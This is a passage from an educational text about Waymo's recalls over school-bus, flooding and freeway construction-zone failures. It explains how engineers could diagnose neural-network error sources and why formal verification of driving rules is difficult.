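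The cars were already stopping, so the system had probably detected the bus. But the phrase "reasoned that it should proceed" could describe a neural network, a hand-written rule or both. The new method may have wrongly predicted the bus's behaviour, or a rule may have given too much weight to clearing the way.

The prediction method and the planner may also have each worked acceptably but no longer fitted together. Suppose the planner starts the car moving when the estimated chance of blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 50%. For a typical stopped school bus, the old prediction method might have given 30%, while a new method that is more accurate overall gives 60%. The planner's inputs would then have undergone a distribution shift even though nothing on the road had changed.

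Under Waymo's fix, staying stopped for the bus took priority over clearing the way. Even if the fix had worked perfectly, it would not have shown that the original priorities caused the failure, because a strict rule can also compensate for a bad prediction.

Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

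In another incident, on 12 January 2026, the immediate explanation was instead a remote worker's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked the worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

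NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry will also look for the causes of these later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because schools close for the summer and police do not catch every violation. For example, Waymo found the first known incident through its own monitoring, and that incident led to no citation.

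The flooding recall covered 3,791 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down instead of stopping. The system may have underestimated the danger, or a rule may have allowed the car to continue despite a correct estimate. Waymo kept its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding while it developed a permanent remedy. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

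Waymo gave two possible explanations for why its cars entered closed freeway construction zones. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, attributes such events to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. These are different faults, and the report leaves open whether one or both occurred. The June update changed both how the cars recognize construction zones and how they prioritize them, so even if it had stopped these failures completely, outsiders could not have known which change mattered.

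The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a new recall over closed lanes but had no final remedy.

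Waymo filed another recall the same day over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a car followed an officer's directions, and that a collision occurred after something temporarily hid the officer from view.

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A driving system can have a good average safety record and still fail repeatedly in rare situations.

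### Tests that could identify the source

Engineers would first have to find out which part of the system failed. They could replay a recording of the incident and replace one part's output with the correct one. If the planner still starts the car when given the correct prediction that the bus will stay where it is, the planner is at least partly at fault. If the car stays put, the prediction is more likely at fault. Running the old prediction method with the same planner would show whether the August change was responsible.

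If the replay points to a neural network, five further tests can help to identify the source of its error:

1. Measure its error on training examples of this type. A high error indicates underfitting, unless the examples are too unclear for any network to do better.
2. Measure its error on fresh examples from the same conditions. If this is much higher than the training error, the network has overfitted or has seen too few examples of the type.
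3. Compare how common the type is in training and in use, and measure the error on examples from use. If the type is rare in both, the failure may simply concern a rare input from the training distribution. If it has become more common or looks different in use, there is a distribution shift.
4. Search among nearly identical inputs. If tiny changes turn right answers into wrong ones, the network is vulnerable to small changes. If tiny changes also correct the recorded failures, those failures are isolated points.
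5. Retrain the network with added examples of the type and, for comparison, with the same number of other examples. An improvement only in the first case suggests that the network lacked suitable data, not capacity.

To illustrate how the tests might work in the school-bus case, suppose a network estimates whether the car is blocking a stopped vehicle, and the developers trained it on summer recordings, which show few school buses picking up children. Waymo has not said that its system works this way, and all the figures below are invented.

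| Test on stopped school buses | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| Error on 400 training examples | 1% |
| Error on 400 fresh summer recordings | 3% |
| Share of all recordings | 0.01% in summer, 0.1% in autumn |
| Error on 400 autumn recordings | 20% |
| Failed autumn recordings that still fail after tiny random changes | 98% |
| Error on new autumn recordings after adding 500 autumn examples to training | 4% |
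| Error on new autumn recordings after adding 500 unrelated examples | 19% |

The main source of error here is distribution shift. The low training error is evidence against underfitting. The rise from 1% to 3% on fresh summer recordings is small enough to be mostly chance, but the rise from 3% to 20% is too large for that. Tiny random changes rarely correct the failures, so the network errs on a range of similar inputs and not only at isolated points. Retraining shows that the same network can learn the autumn cases from examples. Because stopped school buses are rare, these failures would raise the network's average error by only about 0.02 percentage points.

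The developers need to choose the autumn recordings at random from all encounters with stopped school buses, because a sample of the encounters that led to citations would contain only failures. In the search for nearby errors, PGD would probably find tiny changes that fool the network on many summer recordings too, since most networks trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to such attacks. That would reveal a second weakness, but it would not explain why the cars passed buses in autumn.

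These tests also would not show which difference between summer and autumn matters. It could be the children, the low sun or the stop arm. To find out, the developers would have to vary one at a time, as researchers do when they look for a shortcut.

An error rate of 4% would still be far too high for a car that meets school buses every day, and low error rates are hard to confirm. An error that occurs once in 10,000 encounters takes about 30,000 encounters to detect reliably, by the calculation used earlier for cleared X-rays. Simulation can supply more encounters, but only of the kinds its designers included.

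### What prevents a formal proof

The rule for school buses is easy to state in words. For every input *x* from the car's sensors,

if *x* shows a stopped school bus with active signals, the car must stay stopped.

A verifier needs the condition after "if" in mathematical form. For the aircraft networks, it was a set of limits on five quantities such as distance and speed. A car's input could be ten frames from a camera with a million pixels, or 30 million colour values, and nobody has defined "stopped school bus" in terms of them. The definition would have to include buses at dawn, buses half hidden behind a truck, and frames in which the flashing lights are momentarily dark. Developers train networks to recognise objects because they can't write down such definitions.

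The substitutes from the previous section, generative models and small regions around known pictures, would leave out many real buses. Developers could also use a second network to decide which inputs show a school bus. The proof would then not cover any bus that the second network misses, and the first network may miss the same buses.

A more limited proof might be possible for the planner. Its inputs could include whether the system has recognised a school bus, whether the signals are active and how likely the car is to be blocking another vehicle. The specification would then be

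if the system has recognised a school bus with active signals, the planned speed is zero, whatever the other inputs are.

If the planner is simple enough to verify, this check could have found the conflict that Waymo described in its school-bus filing, provided the system had correctly recorded the signals as active. A similar check could verify that the car stops whenever the system detects water that may be too deep. Neither check would help when recognition fails, as it did at the closed ramps in Phoenix. The school-bus check also would not have prevented the 12 January incident if the planner had accepted the remote worker's answer that the signals were inactive, because the planner could then have satisfied the specification while the car drove past the bus.
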